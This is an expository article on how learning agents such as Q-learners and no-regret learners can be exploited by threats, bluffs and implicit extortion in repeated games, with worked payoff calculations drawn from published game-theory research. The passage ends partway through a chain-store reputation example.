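# Training learning agents to resist bluffs and threats in repeated games

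## Repeated games in which a player can threaten

A repeated game, or iterated game, is one that the same players play many times, so each can react to what the other did before. This makes cooperation easier, since players can return favours, but it also lets a player back demands with threats. The player who makes the demand is the threatener, and the player who has to answer it is the target.

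Many players in such games, both people and programs, learn by adjusting their actions to the payoffs they have received, and a threatener can exploit this. If refusing keeps bringing harm, a learner comes to rate it as a bad action and gives in. It may then keep giving in long after the threatener has become unwilling to punish anyone and is only bluffing, because a player that never refuses doesn't find out what refusing would now bring.

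### A demand backed by a costly punishment

In a simple example of such a game, the threatener makes a demand in each round. If the target concedes, it loses c = 2 and the threatener gains g = 2. If the target refuses, the threatener can either punish it or let the refusal pass. If the threatener punishes, the target loses h = 5 and the threatener loses k = 3. If it lets the refusal pass, neither player gains or loses anything.

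| What happens in the round | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The target concedes | −2 | +2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener punishes | −5 | −3 |
| The target refuses and the threatener lets it pass | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty comes from k, the payoff a threatener loses by carrying out its threat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, points out that whoever carries out a threat is directly worse off for causing the harm, and sometimes also risks retaliation or legal action.

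We can solve a single round by working backwards from its last step. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −3 from punishing and 0 from letting the refusal pass, so it lets the refusal pass. A target who can work this out expects 0 from refusing and −2 from conceding, so the target refuses and both players end on 0. This assumes that the target knows the threatener's payoffs and trusts the threatener to act on them. If the threatener enjoyed punishing (k = −1, say), it would punish at the last step, and the target would then concede, since −2 is better than −5.

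*Is that a threat?*, Schiller's philosophical account of what people do when they threaten each other, discusses a textbook game in which a player has a motive to make a threat but not to carry it out. Big Monkey decides first whether to wait or climb, and Little Monkey decides after seeing this. If Big Monkey waits, Little Monkey gets 1 by climbing and 0 by waiting too, so Big Monkey can safely wait and collect 9. Little Monkey would get 4 if Big Monkey climbed, so it has a motive to announce that it will wait no matter what. But once Big Monkey has waited, Little Monkey would get 0 instead of 1 by sticking to the announcement. On Schiller's account, a player who makes a threat is trying to make the other player accept that the game has changed, in this case that Little Monkey no longer has the option of climbing after Big Monkey has waited.

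According to Schiller, a threat can be credible in two ways. Punishing may be the threatener's best response, as it is for a sadist or for somebody who cannot resist the thrill of revenge. Merely looking like such a person can be enough. Or the punishment may be part of a longer plan to build a reputation, in which carrying out the threat now gives others evidence about what will happen in later games.

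Punishing makes no sense in a single round, but in a repeated game it can lead to later concessions. The threatener loses 3 by punishing once and gains 2 from each later concession. If one punishment produces just two concessions that would not otherwise have happened, the threatener finishes 1 ahead.

As is well known, the backward reasoning applies again if both players know which round is the last. The threatener will not punish in the last round, so nothing done in the round before can influence it. The threatener therefore has no reason to punish in that earlier round either, and so on back to the start. The argument is valid, but it requires a target who thinks about the threatener's incentives and still believes the conclusion after suffering a punishment that it ruled out. A player that only tracks its own payoffs does neither, and responds only to the −5 it got when it refused.

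### Threats without words

A threat makes harm conditional on the target's refusal, and the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict that harm. The threatener can declare the condition or let the target learn it. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, by Littman and Stone, describes an undeclared case from the US government's radio spectrum auctions. Because the law treats explicit communication among bidders as collusion, bidders threaten through their bids. When a company enters a rival's market, the rival pushes up prices in the company's own market. Littman and Stone observe that, for this to work, the threatener has to convey what the retaliation will be and convince the other side that it is willing to follow through. The other side has to understand that provoking the retaliation is not in its interest. Repeated punishment can achieve all of this without any announcement.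 When the victim is a learner, this is called implicit extortion, in which the threatener punishes the learner whenever it fails to comply, until it complies.

To concede is to do what the threatener demands, and to resist is to refuse, whether or not a punishment follows. A bluff is a threat that the threatener would not carry out, or would carry out too rarely to make conceding worthwhile. The second case matters in repeated games. If a threatener punishes one refusal in fifty, the threat isn't entirely empty, but it is a bluff for the target's purposes because the target loses only 0.1 per round on average by refusing and 2 by conceding. Schiller's everyday example is a friend who says, when the group can't agree on a film, that maybe they'll just go home, although nobody wants that outcome.

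### Why threats work in Chicken

The two most famous games of conflict give opposite advice about how to treat somebody who threatens to be uncooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive on (defect). Game theorists label the four possible payoffs to a player T, for the temptation of defecting alone; R, for the reward of mutual cooperation; P, for the penalty of mutual defection; and S, for the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, gives the order of preference as T > R > P > S in the Prisoner's Dilemma and T > R > S > P in Chicken. Only the last two letters change places. Clifton's versions of the games put numbers on them:

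| Payoff to a player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| T: defects alone | 0 | 1 |
| R: both cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| S: cooperates alone | −3 | −1 |
| P: both defect | −2 | −10 |

Suppose one player credibly threatens to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player then gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it is sensible to defect as well, and the threat achieves nothing. In Chicken, the other player gets −1 for swerving and −10 for driving on, so it is sensible to swerve, and the driver who made the threat gets 1. Philipps concludes that the way to bring about cooperation is by promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma and by threats in Chicken, but adds that whether the promise or threat is a bluff is a separate question.

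Each driver in Chicken would like to be the one who makes the threat. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and the payoffs don't determine which driver swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomize. With Clifton's numbers, each then drives on one time in ten, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window escapes this uncertainty and wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Littman and Stone remark that there is an incentive to "act stupid" in Chicken, because if nothing can persuade a player to swerve, the opponent eventually will. Philipps finds it morally disturbing that the people who prosper are soft with the tough and tough with the soft.

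The demand game above is a form of Chicken. If both players stand firm, the target gets −5 and the threatener gets −3, and each would do better by backing down when the other stands firm. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also classes blackmail in general as Chicken, using an example with different payoffs in which each side loses ten if the threat is carried out. The post limits this claim to threats that leave the threatener worse off when carried out. It treats other threats as rare because doing harm nearly always means giving up some better use of the effort.

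In a single round of the demand game, however, the target moves first, and a refusal works like the discarded steering wheel because the threatener can no longer change it. The threatener can only choose whether to punish, which would lower its own payoff by 3 and gain it nothing. One round therefore favours the target. In a repeated game, the threatener can regain the advantage by making punishment look like a fixed policy that was in place before the target chose.

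### How a payoff learner works

The simplest learner keeps one number for each action, its estimate of what that action is worth. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sees what payoff arrives, and moves that action's estimate part of the way toward the result. Littman and Stone use a standard method of this type, Q-learning. After the learner takes action i in situation x, receives payoff r and arrives in situation y, it revises its estimate Q by the rule

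Q(x, i) ← α · (r + γ · max Q(y, i′)) + (1 − α) · Q(x, i)

where "max" picks out the best of the estimates for the actions i′ available in the new situation. The symbol α is the learning rate, the weight that the learner gives to its latest payoff against its earlier estimate. At α = 1 it would forget everything but the last round, and near 0 it hardly moves. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, fixes how much later payoffs count compared with the present one.

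Another setting, ε, controls exploration, which means trying an action that currently looks worse to find out what it yields. The learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Without exploration, an unlucky early result could make the learner avoid a good action permanently, because the rule revises an action's estimate only when the learner takes that action.

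Now put this learner in the place of the target. Let it treat every round as the same situation, so that the later payoffs add the same amount whatever it does and γ can be set to 0. It has refused for a while without punishment, and its estimate for refusing stands at 0. Its estimate for conceding is −2. This time the threatener punishes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for refusing is

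0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5

which is still better than −2, and the learner will refuse again. With a learning rate of 0.5 the same punishment would have taken the estimate to −2.5, below the estimate for conceding, and the learner would give in at the next demand. Nothing in the calculation refers to the threatener's cost of 3, or to whether the threatener is likely to pay it a second time.

Littman and Stone call such players followers. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best response to an opponent whose behaviour stays fixed, but the guarantee assumes that the learner's own behaviour does not affect the opponent. A player who knows this can lead, and Littman and Stone tested a strategy that does so. The strategy, Bully, works out which fixed action would earn it the most once the other player has adapted, and then always plays that action. In their version of Chicken, a player gets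 3.5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1.5 for cooperating alone and 1 if both defect, so Bully defects in every round. They ran the game 100 times for 30,000 rounds each, with the learning rate and exploration rate both set to 0.1. Bully's average payoff over the last 5,000 rounds was about 3.38.

Exploration alone accounts for the gap between that and 3.5. A learner that acts at random in a tenth of rounds defects by accident in a twentieth of them, and each accident lowers Bully's payoff by 2.5, or 0.125 per round on average. Apart from its random moves, then, the learner yielded practically every time. Its own average must have been just under 1.5, half the payoff from mutual cooperation. The learner made no mistake by its own standard, because Bully does not bluff, and 1.5 is the most that anyone can get against a player who always defects. Bully's policy is fixed in advance,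 but a threatener can also learn such a policy. Researchers call it opponent shaping when a player learns to act in ways that steer what another learner learns to do.

A learner's memory also affects which threats can influence it. Littman and Stone compared a learner that treats all rounds alike with one that remembers its own previous action. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they paired each with a strategy that cooperates after cooperation and retaliates in the round after a defection. The strategy averaged 2.95 against the learner with a memory, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation, but only 1.38 against the learner without one. The learner without a memory usually could not connect the retaliation with its own earlier defection. In the demand game, the harm comes in the same round as the refusal, so even a learner with no memory can learn that refusing brings harm.

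### Choosing acts and choosing dispositions

All of these learners practise direct maximization, which means they choose each act for the payoff they expect from it. Indirect maximization means choosing a disposition, an objective or a training procedure for the total payoff it will bring, including its effect on how others behave. A disposition is a standing rule for how to act in a kind of situation, such as always refusing threats. Direct and indirect maximization can lead to different acts even when nobody makes a threat. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, imagines a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest but will then move to Florida and so has nothing to gain from returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so the farmer does worse than someone disposed to return the favour. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*,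 accepts that such a disposition can be worth having but denies that this makes it rational to act on it.

How well a disposition serves the target of a threat depends heavily on who is making the threat. A responsive threatener threatens only when the target's disposition makes it profitable, while a committed threatener threatens and punishes regardless of that disposition. Over a hundred rounds of the demand game, a target that always concedes loses 200. A target that always refuses loses nothing against a responsive threatener that can see its disposition, because that threatener never makes a demand, but it loses 500 against a committed threatener.

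## Why a learner gives in to threats that are carried out

Suppose a committed threatener punishes a fixed share q of refusals in the demand game, picking them at random. Refusing then costs the target 5q per round on average, while conceding always costs 2. A learner that tries both actions often enough will come to estimate refusing at about −5q and conceding at −2, so it concedes once

q · h > c, or q > c/h = 2/5

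A threatener who punishes fewer than 40% of refusals is bluffing, and the learner would do better to refuse. Above 40%, conceding is the better action in each round, so a learner that accurately tracks the results of each action will learn to concede.

### The opponent as part of the environment

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threatener who punishes every refusal, the learner gives in after five punishments. Its estimate for refusing starts at 0 and falls to −0.5, −0.95, −1.36, −1.72 and then −2.05, which is below the −2 for conceding. Over those five rounds the learner loses 25 and the threatener spends 15. The next eight concessions bring the threatener 16, so it is ahead after thirteen rounds.

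Punishing only half of the refusals also works, but more slowly. The learner's estimate drifts toward −2.5 and takes about 16 refusals on average to fall below −2. The threatener punishes about eight of these and loses 24 by doing so. Compared with punishing every refusal, it loses more while the learner is learning to give in, but less afterwards, when it punishes only half of the learner's occasional refusals.

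A payoff learner would learn to carry an umbrella by the same arithmetic. If it keeps getting wet when it goes out without one, its estimate for going out without one falls. Rain falls whether or not anyone would respond by carrying an umbrella, whereas people make threats because they expect the target to respond, and the learner keeps no record of this difference.

More sophisticated learning doesn't necessarily help. A learner that plans with a model of what follows from each action, instead of only keeping one number per action, would still give in, because its model would correctly predict that refusal leads to harm.

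### Implicit extortion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this pattern implicit extortion. In his example, someone asks the target for $100 every day. Whenever the target doesn't pay, the sender launches a cyberattack that costs the sender $500 and the target $150. A person would immediately recognize this as extortion, but a payoff learner pays because it finds that paying costs $100 and not paying costs $150.

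An attack costs the attacker more than three times as much as it costs the victim, but the attacker rarely has to carry one out. Once the learner has got used to paying, it refuses only when it explores. Christiano supposes that this happens once in ten requests, which he considers a high rate for important decisions. Over ten days the attacker then collects $900, spends $500 on one attack and keeps $400.

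We can work out when this is profitable in general. Let r be the share of demands that the target refuses, and suppose that the threatener punishes every refusal. The threatener's average payoff per demand is

(1 − r) · g − r · k

and this is positive when r < g/(g + k). In the dollar example the limit is 100/600, or about 17%. In the demand game it is 2/5, so the threatener profits while the target refuses fewer than 40% of demands. (It is a coincidence of the chosen numbers that this matches the 40% chance of punishment above which the learner concedes.) A learner that acts at random in a tenth of rounds refuses only one demand in twenty, which leaves the threatener with an average of 1.75 out of a possible 2.

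Christiano's own condition is slightly different. He multiplies g/c, the threatener's gain per dollar that conceding costs the target, by h/k, the target's harm per dollar that punishing costs the threatener. Extortion is profitable, he says, if the product is greater than the refusal rate. In his example the product is 1 × 0.3, so extortion should be profitable at refusal rates up to 30%. That limit is too high if the threatener punishes every refusal. With two refusals in ten, the threatener collects $800 from the targets who concede and spends $1,000 punishing the two who refuse.

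The condition comes close to being right if the attacker punishes only as often as it needs to. To make refusing as bad as conceding, it has to punish a share c/h of refusals (and very slightly more to make refusing worse), which is two-thirds in the dollar example. Putting this into the calculation gives

(g/c) · (h/k) > r/(1 − r)

This is Christiano's condition with r/(1 − r) on the right instead of r, and the two are nearly equal when refusals are rare. With r/(1 − r), the limit in his example is about 23%. In the demand game, punishing just over 40% of refusals raises the limit from 40% to nearly 62.5%.

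The analysis so far assumes that the target has already learned to comply. Before then, it refuses often, and punishing those refusals can greatly reduce the threatener's own payoff. The learner with two actions took little punishment to teach because its only alternative to refusing was complying. If the target instead had twenty actions other than complying, each with an initial estimate of 0, the threatener would have to punish each one five times before complying looked best, losing a total of 300 in payoff.

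Christiano answers that the threatener can begin with rewards. It could send the target $20 whenever the target sends $10, so that sending money becomes a habit. It then reduces its payment toward $10, leaving the target a small profit. Once the target pays consistently, the threatener starts to punish failures to pay while withdrawing the reward. This works because the learner only compares its estimates for different actions. A gap of 3 between the estimates for two actions affects its choice the same way whether it comes from a bonus for one or a penalty for the other.

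The target may also not be able to tell that someone is extorting it. Christiano imagines a company whose rival organizes a smear campaign every time the company changes its product. To the company, this could look exactly like customers disliking changes, which would be a sensible lesson to learn if it were true. He thinks people are vulnerable too, for example to a social network that subtly reduces the attention users get if they don't visit regularly.

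### Why the learner doesn't notice the cost of paying

An obvious reason not to pay extortionists is that paying attracts more of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats feasible, points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than that if it makes other people more likely to threaten the same target.

The learner would take this loss into account if its estimates included it, but they don't, because the loss arrives late and isn't tied to any particular action. Suppose that after a year of concessions, a second threatener hears about the learner and starts making the same demands. The learner now faces twice as many demands, but neither estimate changes, because it still loses 2 each time it concedes and 5 each time it refuses.

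A learner that gives some weight to the future still gives in to threats. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a loss 100 rounds later counts for about 0.00003 of its size. Christiano makes the more general point that the learner's reputation takes longer to form than the learner takes to adjust its behaviour. By the time the bad consequences come, the learner has made many other choices and can't tell which one caused them. Exploration doesn't help either, because a single experimental refusal only brings another punishment. The learner would have to keep refusing until threateners lost interest, but its estimates would give it no reason to continue.

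This suggests that a threatener needs to be more patient than its target, which Christiano illustrates with evolution. Natural selection also works on results alone and has no defence against extortion, but exploiting it would take a plan that lasts for many generations of the target. Few creatures can plan that far ahead unless the target breeds very quickly. For example, doctors in effect punish bacteria for becoming resistant to an antibiotic. When they find resistant bacteria, they work hard to wipe them out with a different antibiotic, an effort they couldn't keep up if resistance were widespread.

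### Leading a learner in simulations

Christiano's figures are invented, and his argument doesn't include an experiment. Littman and Stone had already run something close to one in 2001, when they tested Bully and one other strategy for leading a learner.

Their other strategy, Godfather, makes an offer and punishes refusal. It looks for a pair of actions that would give both players more than their security level, the payoff a player can guarantee itself however the opponent plays. Godfather plays its half of the pair first and continues as long as the learner plays the other half. If the learner does not, Godfather plays the next round so that the learner can get no more than its security level. In both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection.

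Each strategy played against both the Q-learners with a memory and those without, with the settings given earlier and a discount of 0.9. The scores are again averages over the last 5,000 rounds. In both games each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but a player who defects alone scores 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3.5 in Chicken.

| Average score of | Chicken, against the learner without memory | Chicken, against the learner with memory | Prisoner's Dilemma, against the learner without memory | Prisoner's Dilemma, against the learner with memory |
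|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without memory | 2.45 | 2.39 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Learner with memory | 2.54 | 2.87 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 | 1.38 | 2.95 |

Bully does best in Chicken and gets almost nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a threat to defect doesn't work. Godfather, the retaliating strategy whose Prisoner's Dilemma scores appeared earlier, works in that game only against a learner with a memory. Its threat also leaves that learner better off. Two learners playing each other end up near 1.2 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a learner with a memory that faces Godfather mostly cooperates and gets close to 3. Whether giving in hurts a learner therefore depends on what the threatener demands.

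Godfather averages 2.85 in Chicken against the learner without a memory, even though that learner can't connect the punishment with its own defection. From a preliminary look, Littman and Stone thought that the learner goes through a cycle of a few dozen rounds, in which it cooperates for a while, tries defecting, does well at first, then suffers for it and goes back to cooperating.

The experiment has some limits as evidence about threats. It covers only tiny games and a single set of learning parameters, and it averages only the last 5,000 rounds, which leaves out the payoff the leader gave up while teaching the learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing the learner doesn't lower Godfather's payoff in that round, since defecting always gives a higher payoff there. Chicken is the better comparison with the demand game, because if the learner keeps defecting, Godfather gets 1 for punishing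 it and would have got 1.5 for backing down.

### Extortion with a fixed formula

Godfather settles for an equal split, but *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that a player can demand an unequal one. The paper describes zero-determinant strategies, named after a determinant that becomes zero in the proof. A player using one cooperates with a probability that depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the last round. By choosing these four probabilities correctly, the player can force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

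To extort, the player makes its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of the other player's gain. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 3, the relation is

(extortioner's score − 1) = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

Press and Dyson give a strategy that enforces this:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from what it just did | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus 3 times the other's |
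|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0. For example, after mutual cooperation, the extortioner's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26. Each entry in this column is 1/26 of the entry to its right.

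This gives a shorter proof of the result than the determinant does. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates can't rise or fall forever. The last column must then average zero too. Its average is the extortioner's average gain minus three times the other player's, so the extortioner's average gain must be three times the other player's. The argument holds however the other player behaves. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory doesn't help the other player escape.

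If the other player always defects, both players eventually get stuck in mutual defection and score 1 per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The extortioner then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 per round, and the other player averages 7 × 3/11 = 1.91.

Against the extortioner, the other player can score at most 1.91, which it gets by always cooperating. The two scores have to lie on the extortioner's line, and they rise together along it until they reach the limit of what the game's payoffs allow. At this limit, every round ends either in mutual cooperation or in the extortioner defecting alone, and the other player cooperates in both cases. Whenever the other player improves its own score, the extortioner's score improves by three times as much.

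A player that only tries to raise its own score will therefore tend to reach this outcome. Press and Dyson simulated a player that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the player ended with the best score it could get, 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. They couldn't prove that this always happens, but Chen and Zinger (2014) later did in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, under the usual assumptions about the payoffs. Every path of steady improvement leads to the maximum scores, as long as the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed and the adapting player doesn't stop early or slow down toward a halt.

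Being able to reason about the extortioner only helps if the extortioner might change its mind. A player who expects this can refuse to cooperate, hurting both of them, in the hope of a smaller extortion factor. If the extortioner has set its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing achieves nothing. (Extortioners also do badly in some other settings, such as large populations where they meet one another.)

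The extorted player ends up with 1.91, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so the extortioner is taking most of the benefit of cooperating. In the demand game, the target ends up worse off than if nobody had threatened it, with −2 instead of 0.

### Why low regret is no protection

Learning algorithms that come with a guarantee against every possible opponent are a natural place to look for protection from threats. The best-known guarantee of this kind limits regret, which is the total payoff the best single action would have earned over the whole game minus the total the learner actually earned. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

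This sounds like a guarantee against exploitation, but the comparison keeps the opponent's moves as they were. In the demand game, we can treat the threatener's move as a policy that it chooses before each round, either to punish a refusal or to let it pass. Suppose it chooses to punish in all of a hundred rounds. A target that always concedes loses 200 and has no regret, because always refusing would have lost 500 against those same policies. A target that always refuses has a regret of 300. The calculation never asks whether the threatener would have given up after twenty refusals. (Policy regret, a different measure, does ask this kind of question.)

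The no-regret guarantee pushes the learner to concede, and we can estimate how strongly. Exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, shifts its choices toward actions with better past payoffs. To use it, the learner must find out after each round what every action would have earned. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an upper limit of 2h√(ln k / n) on the algorithm's expected regret per round, where h is the range of the payoffs, k the number of actions and n the number of rounds. With a range of 5, two actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.083 per round, or about 833 in total. Against a threatener who always punishes, each refusal adds 3 to the learner's regret, so on average it can refuse at most about 278 times and must give in to more than 97% of the demands.

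Economists call the payoff that the threatener gets in this way its Stackelberg payoff. In a Stackelberg game, a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower then picks its best reply. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can get through its choice of commitment. In the demand game, the threatener gets its Stackelberg payoff of 2 by committing to punish more than 40% of refusals.

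Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action for which some alternative is at least as good whatever the leader does. The leader doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. It repeats a strategy against which the learner's only best reply is the action the leader wants, so any other action gives the learner a lower expected payoff. A no-regret learner's average loss from such choices must shrink toward zero, so it takes other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds.

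This also means that the threatener loses little by keeping its commitment. Punishing 278 refusals would reduce its total payoff by 834, while the other 9,722 rounds would add 19,444.

### Getting more than the Stackelberg payoff

Some no-regret learners do even worse. Littman and Stone had already suspected that a leader could teach a learner to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds and then go back to teaching. Deng and colleagues showed that changing strategy in the middle of a game can give the leader more than its Stackelberg payoff. Their result covers learners that nearly always choose the action with the best total record so far, which includes exponential weights. In their example, slightly simplified, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

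| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg payoff here is 0. The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it is playing Left. Once the leader switches to Bottom, the total for Left falls by 1 each round and drops below 0 after about five rounds. The learner then moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle is now the best reply, but its total starts at −500 and doesn't reach 0 until the last round. The leader collects 2 in each of about 495 rounds, an average of nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

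The learner finishes with a total of about 0 and has practically no regret, since playing any one of the three actions throughout would have earned no more than 0. But it would have earned about 500 if it had gone straight to Middle when the leader switched. Its record from before the switch kept it from responding to the leader's new behavior.

A stricter standard, low swap regret, prevents this. For each action the learner took, swap regret measures how much better it would have done by playing some other action in those rounds. In the example, the learner would have done much better by playing Middle in all the rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the leader can earn no more per round than its Stackelberg payoff plus an amount that also goes to zero. Hartline adds that this extra amount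 can shrink very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves in sequence need stronger conditions.

When the learner has only two actions, such as conceding and refusing, ordinary no-regret learning already keeps swap regret low, so the leader can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff. This doesn't help the target in the demand game, because the threatener's Stackelberg payoff of 2 is the most it can get from any outcome.

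*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) extends these results to players who must stay within a budget for the whole game, as advertisers do, and the leader keeps its advantage. A learner with a budget can't keep its regret low against every opponent, because it can't know whether to spend now or save. The paper's algorithm still limits the leader to roughly the Stackelberg payoff for games with budgets, but the leader can secure about that much by playing one fixed strategy, or two in succession.

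A leader facing several learners cannot always secure its Stackelberg payoff. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two no-regret learners in which the leader gets strictly less. The paper also proves that the leader can still secure a related payoff, defined by letting the learners coordinate their replies.

Several learners can also be easier to exploit than one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader can still gain by changing its strategy over time when every learner has low swap regret. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this if all the learners use them, but the learners have to solve a hard equilibrium problem in every round.

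A group of learners is non-manipulable if the leader can do no better by varying its strategy than by committing to a single one. Such learners can still give in to threats, because punishing every refusal is a single fixed strategy. A perfectly non-manipulable learner could still lose 2 in nearly every round of the demand game.

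## When a bluff is worth calling

To judge whether a learner gives in too easily, we need to know what a player who reasons about the threatener would do in its place. For such a player, refusing is partly a way to test whether the threatener will follow through. The player risks punishment, but if none comes, the player may be able to stop conceding for good.

### The value of one test

Suppose the target considers only two possibilities. With probability m the threatener punishes every refusal, and otherwise it never punishes. The target also counts each round at 0.9 of the round before. Conceding in every round from now on is then worth

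−2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20

The alternative is to refuse once and act on the result. If the threatener always punishes, the target loses 5 now and concedes from the next round on, which adds 0.9 × (−20) = −18 and makes −23 in total. If the threatener never punishes, the target loses nothing now and nothing later. Refusing once is therefore worth −23m on average, which is better than −20 when

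m < 20/23 ≈ 0.87

A target who is 85% sure that the threat is real should still refuse once. Refusing a real threat lowers the target's payoff by only 3 more than conceding would, and this happens once, whereas conceding to an empty threat lowers it by 2 in every round.

A player who counts only the present round compares −5m with −2, so it refuses only when m is below 0.4. For any discount factor δ, the same comparison gives the limit c/((1 − δ)h + δc):

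| Discount factor | Refuse once if the chance of a real threat is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

A bluffer who punishes occasionally is harder to expose. Suppose the target is unsure whether the threatener punishes every refusal or only a fifth of them. If it is only a fifth, the threat is still a bluff, because refusing lowers the target's payoff by 1 per round on average and conceding lowers it by 2. But one punishment no longer proves that the threat is real. A target who starts out 30% sure that it is real should be 68% sure after one punishment and 91% sure after two.

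Suppose the target refuses once more and concedes forever if it is punished. Against a threatener who always punishes, this is worth −23. Against the bluffer it is worth −11.8, which averages a 20% chance of −23 and an 80% chance of −9 (refusing forever is worth −10, but here it starts a round later). Refusing once more is therefore better than conceding now, which is worth −20, as long as the target is less than about 73% sure that the threat is real. This means the target should refuse a second time and give in after a second punishment. A bluffer punishes two refusals in a row one time in 25, so even a target who reasons perfectly will sometimes concede to a bluff forever.

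In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) defends this general way of reasoning. He thinks players should assign a probability to every later choice in a game and then work backwards from the end, as if solving a one-player decision problem.

This test can fail if the threatener works out what the target is doing. Suppose an ordinary threatener dislikes punishing and has the same discount factor of 0.9. If it knows that one punishment will make the target concede forever, it will punish the refusal, giving up 3 now for later concessions worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. The target will then wrongly conclude that the threatener always punishes. Only a threatener with a discount factor below 0.6 would let the refusal pass, because even endless concessions would be worth less than 3 to it.

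### The chain-store paradox

The game theorist Reinhard Selten studied this problem with a story about a chain store. The chain has a branch in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Entering corresponds to refusing a demand, and the price war corresponds to the punishment.

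Everybody knows which town is the last, so the backward argument from the last round applies here too and implies that the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out the odd implication that, even if the chain has fought every rival so far, the next rival remains completely confident that it will not fight again. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed players not to follow it, and he looked for an explanation in the limits of human rationality.

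Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a much smaller change is enough. The rivals can be fully rational, as long as they think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. Even a chain that doesn't enjoy fighting then has a reason to fight, because sharing a market would reveal that it doesn't.

We can work through a short version with the target's payoffs from the demand game. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 instead of 3, so one later concession more than makes up for the loss. The threatener meets a different target in each round. The threatener has a 10% chance of being a tough type that always punishes, and is otherwise ordinary.

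An ordinary threatener never punishes in the last round. The last target therefore refuses if it believes the chance that the threatener is a tough type is below 40%, and concedes if it believes the chance is higher.

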